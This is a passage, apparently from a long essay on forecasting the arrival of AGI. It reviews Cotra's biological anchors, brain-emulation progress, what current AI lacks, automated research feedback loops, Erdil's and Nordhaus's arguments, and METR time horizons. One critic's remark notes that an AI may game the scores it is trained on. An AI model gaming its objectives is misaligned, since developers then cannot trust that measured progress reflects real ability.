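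H is the horizon length, roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model was an improvement. This is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take a year for one that runs a company. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible. She thought short horizons would be enough to automate more than 5% of economically valuable work, including customer service and routine coding. But evolution shaped human abilities over generations lasting years, so training a machine to have all of them might require equally slow feedback.

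If N is set at 10¹⁴ for illustration, a 30-second horizon gives 10¹⁶ × 30 × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. A horizon of about eight hours gives a thousand times the 30-second result, and one of about a year gives a million times that result.

Cotra combined three versions of this calculation with three other comparisons, or "anchors":

| Anchor | What it assumes | Typical training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
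| Lifetime | Training takes as much as a brain does while growing up, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback comes within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback comes within hours or days | 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Genome | The model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
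| Evolution | Training takes as much as all nervous systems did over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Epoch AI explains that the other 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

Cotra converted these requirements into dates by projecting three trends. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and that figure to double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also expected better algorithms to reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Forecasters combine growth in computation and improvements in algorithms into a single quantity called effective compute.

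Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her best guess was an 18% chance by 2036 and 80% by 2100. Her conservative inputs lowered the chance by 2036 to 2% and moved the median to 2090, while her aggressive inputs raised the chance by 2036 to 45%. When she released the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of the numbers were still "very much in flux". One reader there compared it to a climate model, because people who disagree with an input can change it and see how the forecast changes. That reader would first have lowered the training requirements substantially.

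In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040. She now had an easier target in mind, AI that could automate research and development, and thought it more likely that training with short horizons would be enough. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale without hitting an obvious obstacle. She has since revised her views further in the same direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concedes that her January 2026 forecasts of AI's software skills were already too conservative.

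### How much the growth rate matters

Suppose the best models were trained with 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. If this grows tenfold a year, it will reach 10³⁰ in 4 years and 10³⁶ in 10. If it grows threefold a year, it will reach those levels in about 8 and 21 years.

If available computation grows tenfold a year, two people who disagree by a factor of a million about how much is required will differ by only six years in their forecasts, or by nearly 13 if it grows threefold a year. The odder anchors therefore affect the date less than one might expect from their enormous numbers, while an error in the growth rate affects the date from every anchor.

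Tenfold growth can't last very long, though, because part of it comes from spending. If the cost of a training run rises 2.5 times a year, a run that costs $1 billion today will cost nearly $100 billion in five years and more than $9 trillion in ten. Suppose growth is tenfold for five years and then falls to fourfold because only chips and algorithms are still improving. Reaching 10³⁶ then takes about 13 years instead of 10. If growth falls to twofold, it takes about 22. This method gives a wait of decades only if the requirement is high and growth slows before anyone reaches it. A requirement of 10³⁰ would leave little time for a slowdown to matter.

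### Can biology date AI at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in December 2021, arguing that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that a figure for one is no guide to the other, and that earlier forecasts of this kind had failed for that reason. The writer Scott Alexander summarizes part of his case in *Bio Anchors*. Yudkowsky thought that Moravec went wrong by ignoring training, and that the right comparison for training lies somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by chance, and childhood, in which an intelligent mind learns as much as it can from its experience. New methods would make AI training less like evolution and more like childhood, and so more efficient. He expected this to happen in jumps that no smooth trend in algorithms would capture, so he expected AGI well before 2050.

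Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that the method is better at bounding the date than at pinpointing it. Cotra argued that the methods of 2020 would probably produce transformative AI if given enough computation. A better method might produce it first, but that would only bring the date forward. Karnofsky added that if her trends hold, even the most extreme requirements for computation will probably become affordable this century. On this reading, Yudkowsky's objection is a reason to expect AI earlier than the anchors imply, but it does not change the late end of the forecast.

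In a review posted in November 2022, Jennifer Lin challenged the late end of the forecast range. She gave reasons to doubt that existing architectures would scale up to AGI at all. Repeating evolution's search might not succeed either, because a search needs a set of candidate designs, and nobody knows how to specify one that contains a design capable of AGI and that a computer can search efficiently. Without such a set, even 10⁴¹ FLOP may produce nothing useful.

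Lin's point seems logically right, and it makes Karnofsky's bound a judgment about how far present methods can go. Cotra's 10% probability that "all the anchors are too low" allows for this, and a reader who finds Lin persuasive could raise it to 30% or 40%. That would add a lot of probability after 2100 but hardly change the expected date if present methods do work.

### Six years of results

Alexander revisited the forecast in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He draws on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's later extension of Cotra's model. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. The measured factor was 10.7, because computation grew by a factor of 3.6 and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3.

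Cotra's 2020 assumptions about spending and chip prices were impressively close. The forecast left out the lengthening of training runs, which made its dates somewhat too late. The most important error was about algorithms, which Cotra assumed would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual rate was 3 times.

One anchor shows roughly how large that error was. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor of 10³⁴ was 10¹¹ times as much. At growth of 3.6 times a year, closing that gap takes 20 years. Correcting only the algorithmic figure reduces this to 12 years, and correcting the rest removes about one more year. Crox's version of the full model gives AGI in 2030. Sarma and colleagues find that models of this type now generally center on the 2030s, and they recommend independent checks of the influential ones.

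Cotra had said that algorithms were the part of the model she had researched least. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress than this because researchers can tune their methods to a narrow test more easily than to a broad ability. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about a third of her error, and her reliance on the study accounts for the rest. Alexander's explanation is that efficiency improves much faster on hard problems than on easy ones like matching the 2012 classifier, where researchers had already found most of the savings.

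The horizon lengths are harder to judge. Alexander notes that AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, which evidently wasn't enough for AGI, and he doubts that AGI needs a horizon of years. He thinks the two errors roughly cancel. However, he equates the length of task a model can do with Cotra's horizon, which is how long it takes to get feedback during training. Models that learned largely by predicting the next word can now do work that takes people hours. This suggests that training with short horizons can produce more capable models than her central case assumed, which is another reason to expect AGI earlier.

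Her framework also doesn't separately account for the computation a model uses while answering. Since 2024, AI companies have trained "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before they reply. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the top score on its index of capabilities began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when these models appeared. This speedup moved the date earlier, though Alexander considers it a kink in the trend, too small to be the paradigm shift Yudkowsky predicted.

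On the figures Alexander cites, algorithms contributed nearly as much as computation to the improvement since 2020, although he writes that it "really has come from compute". If computation grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, algorithms account for about 46% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. On Cotra's assumptions, their share was only about a fifth.

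The size of the largest training run, which Cotra's forecast tracks most directly, has therefore become a poorer guide to what AI can do. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, at most half what it had used for GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model.

None of these results test the anchors themselves, because nobody will know how much computation AGI needs until someone builds it. But the anchors become easier to test as computation grows. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods, which already exceeds the lifetime anchor. At the measured growth rate, effective compute will pass the short-horizon anchor around 2030, the medium one around 2032 and the long one around 2035. Even if spending on training stops growing now, continued progress in chips and algorithms would push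 effective compute past the long-horizon anchor by about 2040. If effective compute passes that anchor and AGI still hasn't arrived, the cause will probably be something that Cotra's formula leaves out, as Lin suspected.

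## Forecasts that wait for brain emulation or missing abilities

Many researchers think AGI needs something that more computation will not supply. A few have proposed whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in enough detail that the copy thinks. This would have to wait for better microscopes and better neuroscience. A larger group believes current AI lacks particular abilities, such as learning on the job, and that nobody has yet discovered how to provide them.

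### Copying a brain

In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, divided the work of emulating a brain into three steps:

- Scanning. Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each slice finely enough to show the synapses. This destroys the brain.
- Translation. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, finds its connections and estimates how each one affects the next cell. The result is a model with a value for every parameter.
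- Simulation. A computer runs the model, connected to a simulated body and surroundings.

Emulating a brain would require knowing which details to copy, but not understanding how the brain thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing power to emulate a human brain at different levels of detail. They gave 2019 if it is enough to model when neurons fire, 2033 if the model must include the electrical behavior of each part of a neuron, 2044 if it must include the cell's chemistry, and 2111 if it must follow single molecules. The 2019 estimate was wrong, because that level of detail requires 10¹⁸ operations per second and $1 million still buys less than that.

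Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, concluded that if modelling the brain's electrical activity is enough, a human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulations of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. In 2014, Sandberg combined his uncertainty about computers, scanning and neuroscience in a statistical model. Its median date for a human emulation, if one ever arrives, was around 2060, with roughly a 10% chance before 2040.

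### From the worm to the mouse

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed how far the work had come:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Neurons that researchers can record at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | All | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | About 80%, roughly once a second |
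| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | All | Most of the brain, but rarely cell by cell |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | Up to 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | About 100 |

John White and colleagues published the worm's wiring in 1986. Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published the next complete map of an adult brain in 2024, in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, which covers 139,255 neurons in a female fruit fly. The largest mouse sample, from the MICrONS consortium, is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Also in 2024, Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues described a human sample of similar size. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and people had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of them.

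Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the worm's wiring cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars and that recent zebrafish work costs about $100 per neuron, so the cost has halved roughly every five years. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. To map a human brain for $10 billion, the cost would have to fall to about 12 cents per neuron, which would happen in the late 2070s if the trend continued.

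Extrapolating that trend may be too pessimistic, because most of the cost is human labor that AI is starting to replace. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the software's tracing errors another $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI tools have cut the main kinds of error by a factor of ten or more, so correction now costs about as much as imaging for cubic-millimeter samples. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total would be about half a billion dollars.

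Imaging would still be slow. Wellcome assumed that 20 electron microscopes would take about five years to image a mouse brain, while Zanichelli and colleagues think it would take 40 to 50, each with 91 beams. Even that may be too few, because one current project plans to spend five years using two such microscopes to image up to 10 cubic millimeters, about 2% of a mouse brain. At that rate, imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take about 90 microscopes. A human brain is nearly 3,000 times larger than a mouse brain.

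Translation is harder to put a date on. Electron microscopes show which neurons connect but reveal few of the molecules that determine how strongly a signal acts. Researchers can estimate the missing values by recording a living brain and adjusting the model to match, but light scatters too much in a mouse's brain for them to record its deeper cells. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology that would record all of a mouse's neurons at once. Anyone emulating a mouse would therefore have to predict how its neurons behave from how they look, using rules worked out in flies and fish.

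Nobody has shown that brain emulation works even in the smallest animal. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons acknowledges the critics' complaint that scientists have had a map of the worm's wiring since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm. Simple models based on the fly's wiring predict how its feeding and grooming circuits respond, but as of the 2025 review, nobody had run a whole fly brain with every neuron active at its natural resting level.

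Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which one modern chip can provide, and one to two terabytes of memory, several times what the chip holds. Researchers have also run networks close to the size of a human brain on large clusters of chips, though without a real brain's wiring.

The field's most famous forecast failed. In 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised to simulate a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. By 2024, the Blue Brain Project, which he founded, had modeled 4.2 million neurons of a rat's cortex, about one for every 20,000 in a human brain, and had inferred their wiring from statistics.

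Current forecasts for small animals are more modest. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade and cost at most a few hundred million dollars. Imaging a mouse brain would take at least five years once the microscopes were funded, so the late 2030s would be early for a mouse emulation. Experts' dates for human emulation start in the mid-2040s, and usually refer to a few seconds of simulated activity.

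None of this implies that AGI requires brain emulation. Schons, quoted by the Allen Institute, says that language models are already brain simulators in a sense, because they reproduce some human behavior with a different architecture. AGI requires only the behavior, whereas an emulation must also produce it for the same reasons a brain does. In a forecast, emulation works better as a fallback than as a prerequisite, because someone who expects every other approach to fail can still put some probability on human-level AI in the second half of the century.

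### Four views of what is missing

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that language models lack a world model, which would let them predict how a situation will develop and how their own actions would change it. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), his paper, proposes a system that learns by predicting an abstract description of what comes next. He sees little point in predicting every pixel of a video, because details such as the exact movement of leaves on a tree are unpredictable and unimportant. The system would plan by testing actions in its model before taking them. In October 2024, LeCun wrote that human-level AI would take several years "if not a decade", and might take much longer.

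François Chollet thinks the missing ability is learning from little data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By this standard, a model that passes an exam after training on millions of similar questions may be skilled without being very intelligent. In each colored-grid puzzle of his ARC test, the solver must work out a new rule from a few examples. In 2025, he said he had shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years away to about five, because models had begun to adapt to unfamiliar problems.

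Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects AGI to need a different learning algorithm, closer to the one that lets people master a subject nobody has taught them. He doesn't think this means AGI will be slow to arrive. *Foom & Doom* (2025) argues that the brain's algorithm is fairly simple and that today's computers can already run it. Byrnes thinks that once someone has the algorithm partly working, 30 person-years of research or less might turn an obscure project into superintelligence. He is very uncertain about when that work will start. Copying the brain's learning algorithm doesn't require scanning a brain, so slow progress in brain emulation is poor evidence about how long this approach will take.

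Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was a decade away. He said that AI agents could not retain what people taught them and were poor at using computers, among other weaknesses. He thought these problems were difficult but solvable. He arrived at ten years by intuition, after about 15 years of watching AI predictions succeed and fail.

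LeCun, Chollet and Karpathy are among the best-known critics of the idea that larger language models will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence, yet their central estimates for its arrival are all about ten years or less. A forecast of several decades needs support beyond their arguments.

People who expect a long wait often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In its 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76% of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was not about dates, so a researcher who expected the missing method in 2027 and one who expected it in 2090 could both have given that answer. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Reasoning models use much of the same technology as earlier language models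 but add a new kind of training, so some respondents might count them as scaling and others as a new idea.

### How long does a missing idea take?

Two people can agree on what is missing and how hard each problem is, and still give very different dates because they disagree about how the problems are related. Suppose AGI requires solving six problems, each of which takes five years on average, with a constant chance of success each year. If the problems are independent and researchers can work on all six at once, they have an even chance of finishing within about 11 years. If they must solve each problem before starting the next, they need about 28 years for an even chance. If a single discovery that also takes five years on average would solve all six, they need about three and a half years.

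The history of particular gaps gives some idea of how long they last:

| Gap | When researchers posed it | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense reading, tested with ambiguous pronouns | 2012 | Models reached about 90% in 2019 |
| Chollet's original ARC puzzles | 2019 | OpenAI's o3 reached 88% in December 2024 |
| Learning new things without losing old ones | 1989 | Open |
| Learning from as few examples as people need | 2016 or earlier | Open, except on some narrow tasks |

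The ARC puzzles show how misleading slow progress can be. Language models' scores rose from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in mid-2024, and a straight line through those points would have reached 85% in the late 2080s. The o3 model reached that score within months, although it used an enormous amount of computation and still failed some puzzles that people find easy. The older complaint that language models know a great deal but never connect ideas to make discoveries also became much less convincing in mathematics during 2026.

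But passing a test is easier than acquiring the ability it represents. In 2019, models that could resolve ambiguous pronouns still lacked much common sense. The remaining gaps are also the ones that matter most to critics. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that training a neural network on a second set of facts could make it abruptly lose the first, and researchers have worked on this problem ever since. Another gap is learning from few examples. *The data black hole at the center of AI* questions whether training has become much more efficient in recent years, and attributes most of the improvement in AI to more and better data.

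By Laplace's rule, a gap that has stayed open for 37 years has an even chance of staying open for another 38. This is probably the best argument that closing the gap will take decades, but it counts years instead of effort, which is also its weakness when applied to AGI as a whole. A network that kept learning would have had little commercial value for most of those years, but now it might be worth trillions of dollars.

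A new idea may also need time to mature. In 1986, researchers popularized the standard method of training neural networks, but it did not become dominant until 2012, when they had the data and chips it needed. By contrast, ChatGPT came only five years after the transformer, the design behind modern language models. If a new idea were discovered in 2027, the data centers would already be built, though they might not suit it.

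### Patel's change of view

Dwarkesh Patel has strongly influenced the debate over continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. In a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student gets one attempt and then leaves, and the teacher writes instructions for the next one. A model could learn his preferences during a session, but it lost them afterward. He thought that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

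He gave even odds that AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as well as a person can by 2032. After 2030, he expected the yearly chance of AGI to drop sharply, because companies could not keep quadrupling training computation every year.

A writer on the *AI 2027* scenario replied that he saw even odds of AI achieving continual learning by the end of 2028. He chose the earlier date mainly because he expected AI to be speeding up research by then. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the gap was one of degree, because models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each example but were improving at both. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel about the problem, while Amodei was more hopeful. In *Dwarkesh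 Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) still doubted forecasts that AGI would arrive soon. He saw little reason for companies to spend so much on training skills into models in advance if AI that learned like a person was close.

By November 2026, Patel had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to equal or surpass the best experts in every field by 2030. His earlier date of 2032 was for AI that learns on the job, while the 2030 date is for superintelligence, so his forecast changed by more than the two years between the dates.

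In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel notes that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but still can't be his video editor, which was his 2025 example of learning on the job. He has changed his mind about who will close this gap in learning. He now thinks that AI can improve AI without first learning as people do, because researchers can measure whether a change to a model helps, and many advances combine existing ideas. He expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

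In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research. He says that people with long timelines usually accept that AI may automate its own development. They doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to a system that equals experts in everything, because that may require data from other fields that a computer can't generate. Tadepalli finds this argument plausible but says he hasn't studied it enough to be confident. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering behind large models within a few years, which would make experiments much easier without making the models very different in kind.

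Cindy Wu, another critic, argued that much of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into something a computer can score without the AI gaming it. Patel answers that general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he helped fund, which found that better data had contributed more than better architectures to improvements in the first stage of training since 2019. The data had improved mainly because machine learning researchers found better ways to filter it and generate more, and AI could presumably take over that work. This answer is reasonable for text but weaker for skills that leave few records, such as what an editor learns from six months of an employer's reactions.

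The disagreement is now narrower than the labels "short" and "long" suggest. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a debate in which Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, earlier than the 2045 he had previously given for remote work alone. He also expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online store for computer games. That would be good evidence that the gap Chollet describes is closing if the AI needed only as many hours of practice as a person, but weak evidence if it needed thousands of times as many.

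## Forecasts that depend on AI automating research

Many people who expect AGI soon think AI will first become good at AI research and then help develop the other abilities it lacks. They rarely claim to know already how to supply each of those abilities. If they are right, decades of progress at the ordinary rate could happen in a few years, and any forecast that assumes the ordinary rate throughout will put AGI far too late. A forecaster who expects a long wait needs a reason to think that automated research will come late or achieve less than its proponents expect.

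### How the loop works

In a series of essays in 2021, Karnofsky described AI that can do essentially all the human work that advances science and technology. He called it PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". It could transform the economy even if it were bad at many jobs, because it could invent better AI, better robots and much else.

Karnofsky based his argument for a sudden acceleration on economic history. For thousands of years, new ideas let people grow more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. This feedback loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company that earns more money can buy more computers and run more AI systems that do research. He estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

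Davidson turned this loop into a simulation in 2023, building on Cotra's biological anchors. Each cycle has four steps:

1. A company trains a model with more effective compute, and AI becomes able to do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, including research tasks.
2. Companies run many copies of the model, which work on chips and algorithms alongside people.
3. The extra research makes chips cheaper and algorithms more efficient. AI also earns money, which attracts more investment.
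4. The next training run uses more effective compute, so AI can do still more of the research.

Davidson estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. In his central case, this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, as Cotra and Davidson had expected, that would take about seven years without help from AI. At the factor of 10.7 a year that Crox found, it would take about four. Davidson's median estimate, which includes AI's help, was about three years, and he gave an 80% chance that it would take less than ten.

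How fast the loop runs depends heavily on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling the efficiency of its software doubles the number of AI researchers. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research to date. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the previous one.

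| r | Each doubling of efficiency takes | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21% less time than the last | 2.2 years |
| 1 | The same time as the last | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 35% more time than the last | 27 years |

A software-only singularity is runaway progress, as in the top row, without matching growth in hardware. Estimates of r are rough, and values above and below 1 are both plausible, so two people can accept the same feedback loop and still make forecasts that differ by decades.

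### Bottlenecks

The simplest objection to the loop is that some of the work won't speed up. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work a hundred times faster but leaves the other 10 days unchanged. The project now takes 10.9 days, so it is only about nine times faster. Even if the automated part were infinitely fast, the project would be only ten times faster.

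The part of the project that AI doesn't speed up might be waiting for an experiment to finish, for a factory to deliver chips, or for customers to try a product. The size of that part matters more than how fast AI does the rest. Speeding up 99% of the project a hundredfold would make the whole project about fifty times faster, but speeding up only half of it by the same factor would make the whole slightly less than twice as fast.

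A ninefold speedup would still fit 30 years of progress into a little over three. The objection therefore supports a wait of decades only if the unchanged share is much larger than 10%, or if AI takes decades to automate the rest. It also depends on researchers continuing to work in the same way. If thinking became much faster but experiments did not, they would presumably think more and run fewer experiments, which would reduce the unchanged share. One of the main disagreements about automated research is how far thinking can replace experiments.

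### Erdil's case for twenty years

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, and about a 30% chance of it happening within ten. He wrote in April 2025, before most of the evidence about automated research described below had appeared. He thought that people with shorter timelines were extrapolating from how impressive AI seemed, without knowing how impressive it would have to be to do every remote job.

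He preferred to extrapolate revenue. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and, by his estimate, about $20 trillion worldwide. He asked when Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, would earn that much. It would take seven or eight years if Nvidia's recent exponential growth continued, but he expected growth to slow. Internet companies' revenue had doubled every year in the 1990s but, after adjusting for inflation, had doubled at most twice since 2000.

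Even a moderate slowdown in growth can add many years. Seven doublings take seven years at a constant rate of one a year. If the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, as Erdil thought most plausible, they take 26 years. If the growth rate halves with each doubling, as happens when revenue rises by a fixed amount each year, they take 127 years.

An intelligence explosion inside an AI company could make the revenue trend irrelevant, so Erdil also had to argue against a software-only singularity. He doubted that a researcher's job is much easier to automate than other remote work, because both involve messy details that coding tests leave out. He also expected shortages of data and computing power for experiments to stop the feedback loop of AI improving AI. Many improvements in algorithms work only at large scale, so researchers can't discover them by running small experiments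 and thinking harder.

Erdil called these arguments "not very strong". He still gave about a 10% chance that, within the following decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computation no more than doubled. He thought a broader economic acceleration was quite plausible, but only after AI had automated much of the economy, because sustaining it would take more chips and data as well as more research.

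His last argument uses Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are easy for people and hard for machines, while some abstract reasoning is the opposite. Evolution has had a long time to make brains efficient at perception and movement. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but Erdil put their advantage at about a thousandfold in translation and less than tenfold in online research by AI agents. He expected the advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on tasks better suited to the brain.

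If AI will need about as much computation as the people it replaces, automating all remote work will take an enormous number of chips. Erdil used 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a brain, or about 10²⁵ for all of humanity. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data center chips together could do about 4 × 10²¹, as much as 4 million brains. He calculated that, in 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year could provide 10²⁶.

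This is a good argument about when AI could replace remote workers everywhere, but a weaker one about when AI could first do any remote job. AI might reach that point when there are only enough chips for a few million AI workers, which would be plenty for AI research because it employs far fewer people. So Erdil's long median depends mostly on his doubts about the software loop, which he admits are tentative.

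### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics, searched economic statistics for signs that growth would soon accelerate. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first released in 2015 and published in 2021, defined a singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year.

In his model, the outcome depends on how easily computers can substitute for other inputs, such as workers and buildings. If they substitute easily, businesses will keep switching to them as they get cheaper, and computing will take a growing share of the economy until it dominates. If they don't, computing's share will shrink as it gets cheaper, just as food takes a smaller share of most families' income now that it is much more plentiful, and the scarce inputs will hold back growth.

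Nordhaus derived several tests from this. Before a singularity, productivity should grow faster and faster, capital should take a rising share of income, and information technology should make up a rising share of capital. Most of the tests failed; for example, productivity growth had not accelerated. The shares of capital and information technology were rising, but so slowly that he estimated a singularity was roughly a century or more away.

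The tests are useful because they measure effects on the whole economy, which a benchmark can't do. But they would give little warning of a fast change. An input that makes up 1% of the economy will take 98 years to reach half of it if its share grows by half a percentage point a year, but less than six years if its share doubles every year. In Davidson's median case, where AI goes from doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them in three years, most of the tests could fail until shortly before the end of that period. Nordhaus's results are therefore good evidence that no broad acceleration had begun when he collected his data, but weak evidence about the following decades.

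### Time horizons

METR's time horizon gives an earlier signal than revenue or productivity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results that estimates the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

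An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though it usually finishes much faster than they do. Its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

According to METR (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025.

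A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 is a 74-fold increase, or 6.2 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would reach a horizon of one work-year in about 22 months, in the fall of 2028. If the doubling time went back to seven months, AI would get there in mid-2030.

Errors in the measured horizons would hardly change these dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals only about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

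A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, so this problem affects the older part of the trend more than the recent part. But both Fithian and METR had few very long tasks. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

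The largest problem is that METR's tasks are more self-contained than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can usually check. The people who attempt the tasks know no more about the project than a new contractor would. An employee's year of work also includes learning what colleagues want, choosing what to do next and dealing with the effects of earlier mistakes. METR points out that a thousand separate one-hour math problems don't make a thousand-hour task, and it is hard to design a test that really takes a year.

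Results from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. That suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours on this work, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. The agents did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

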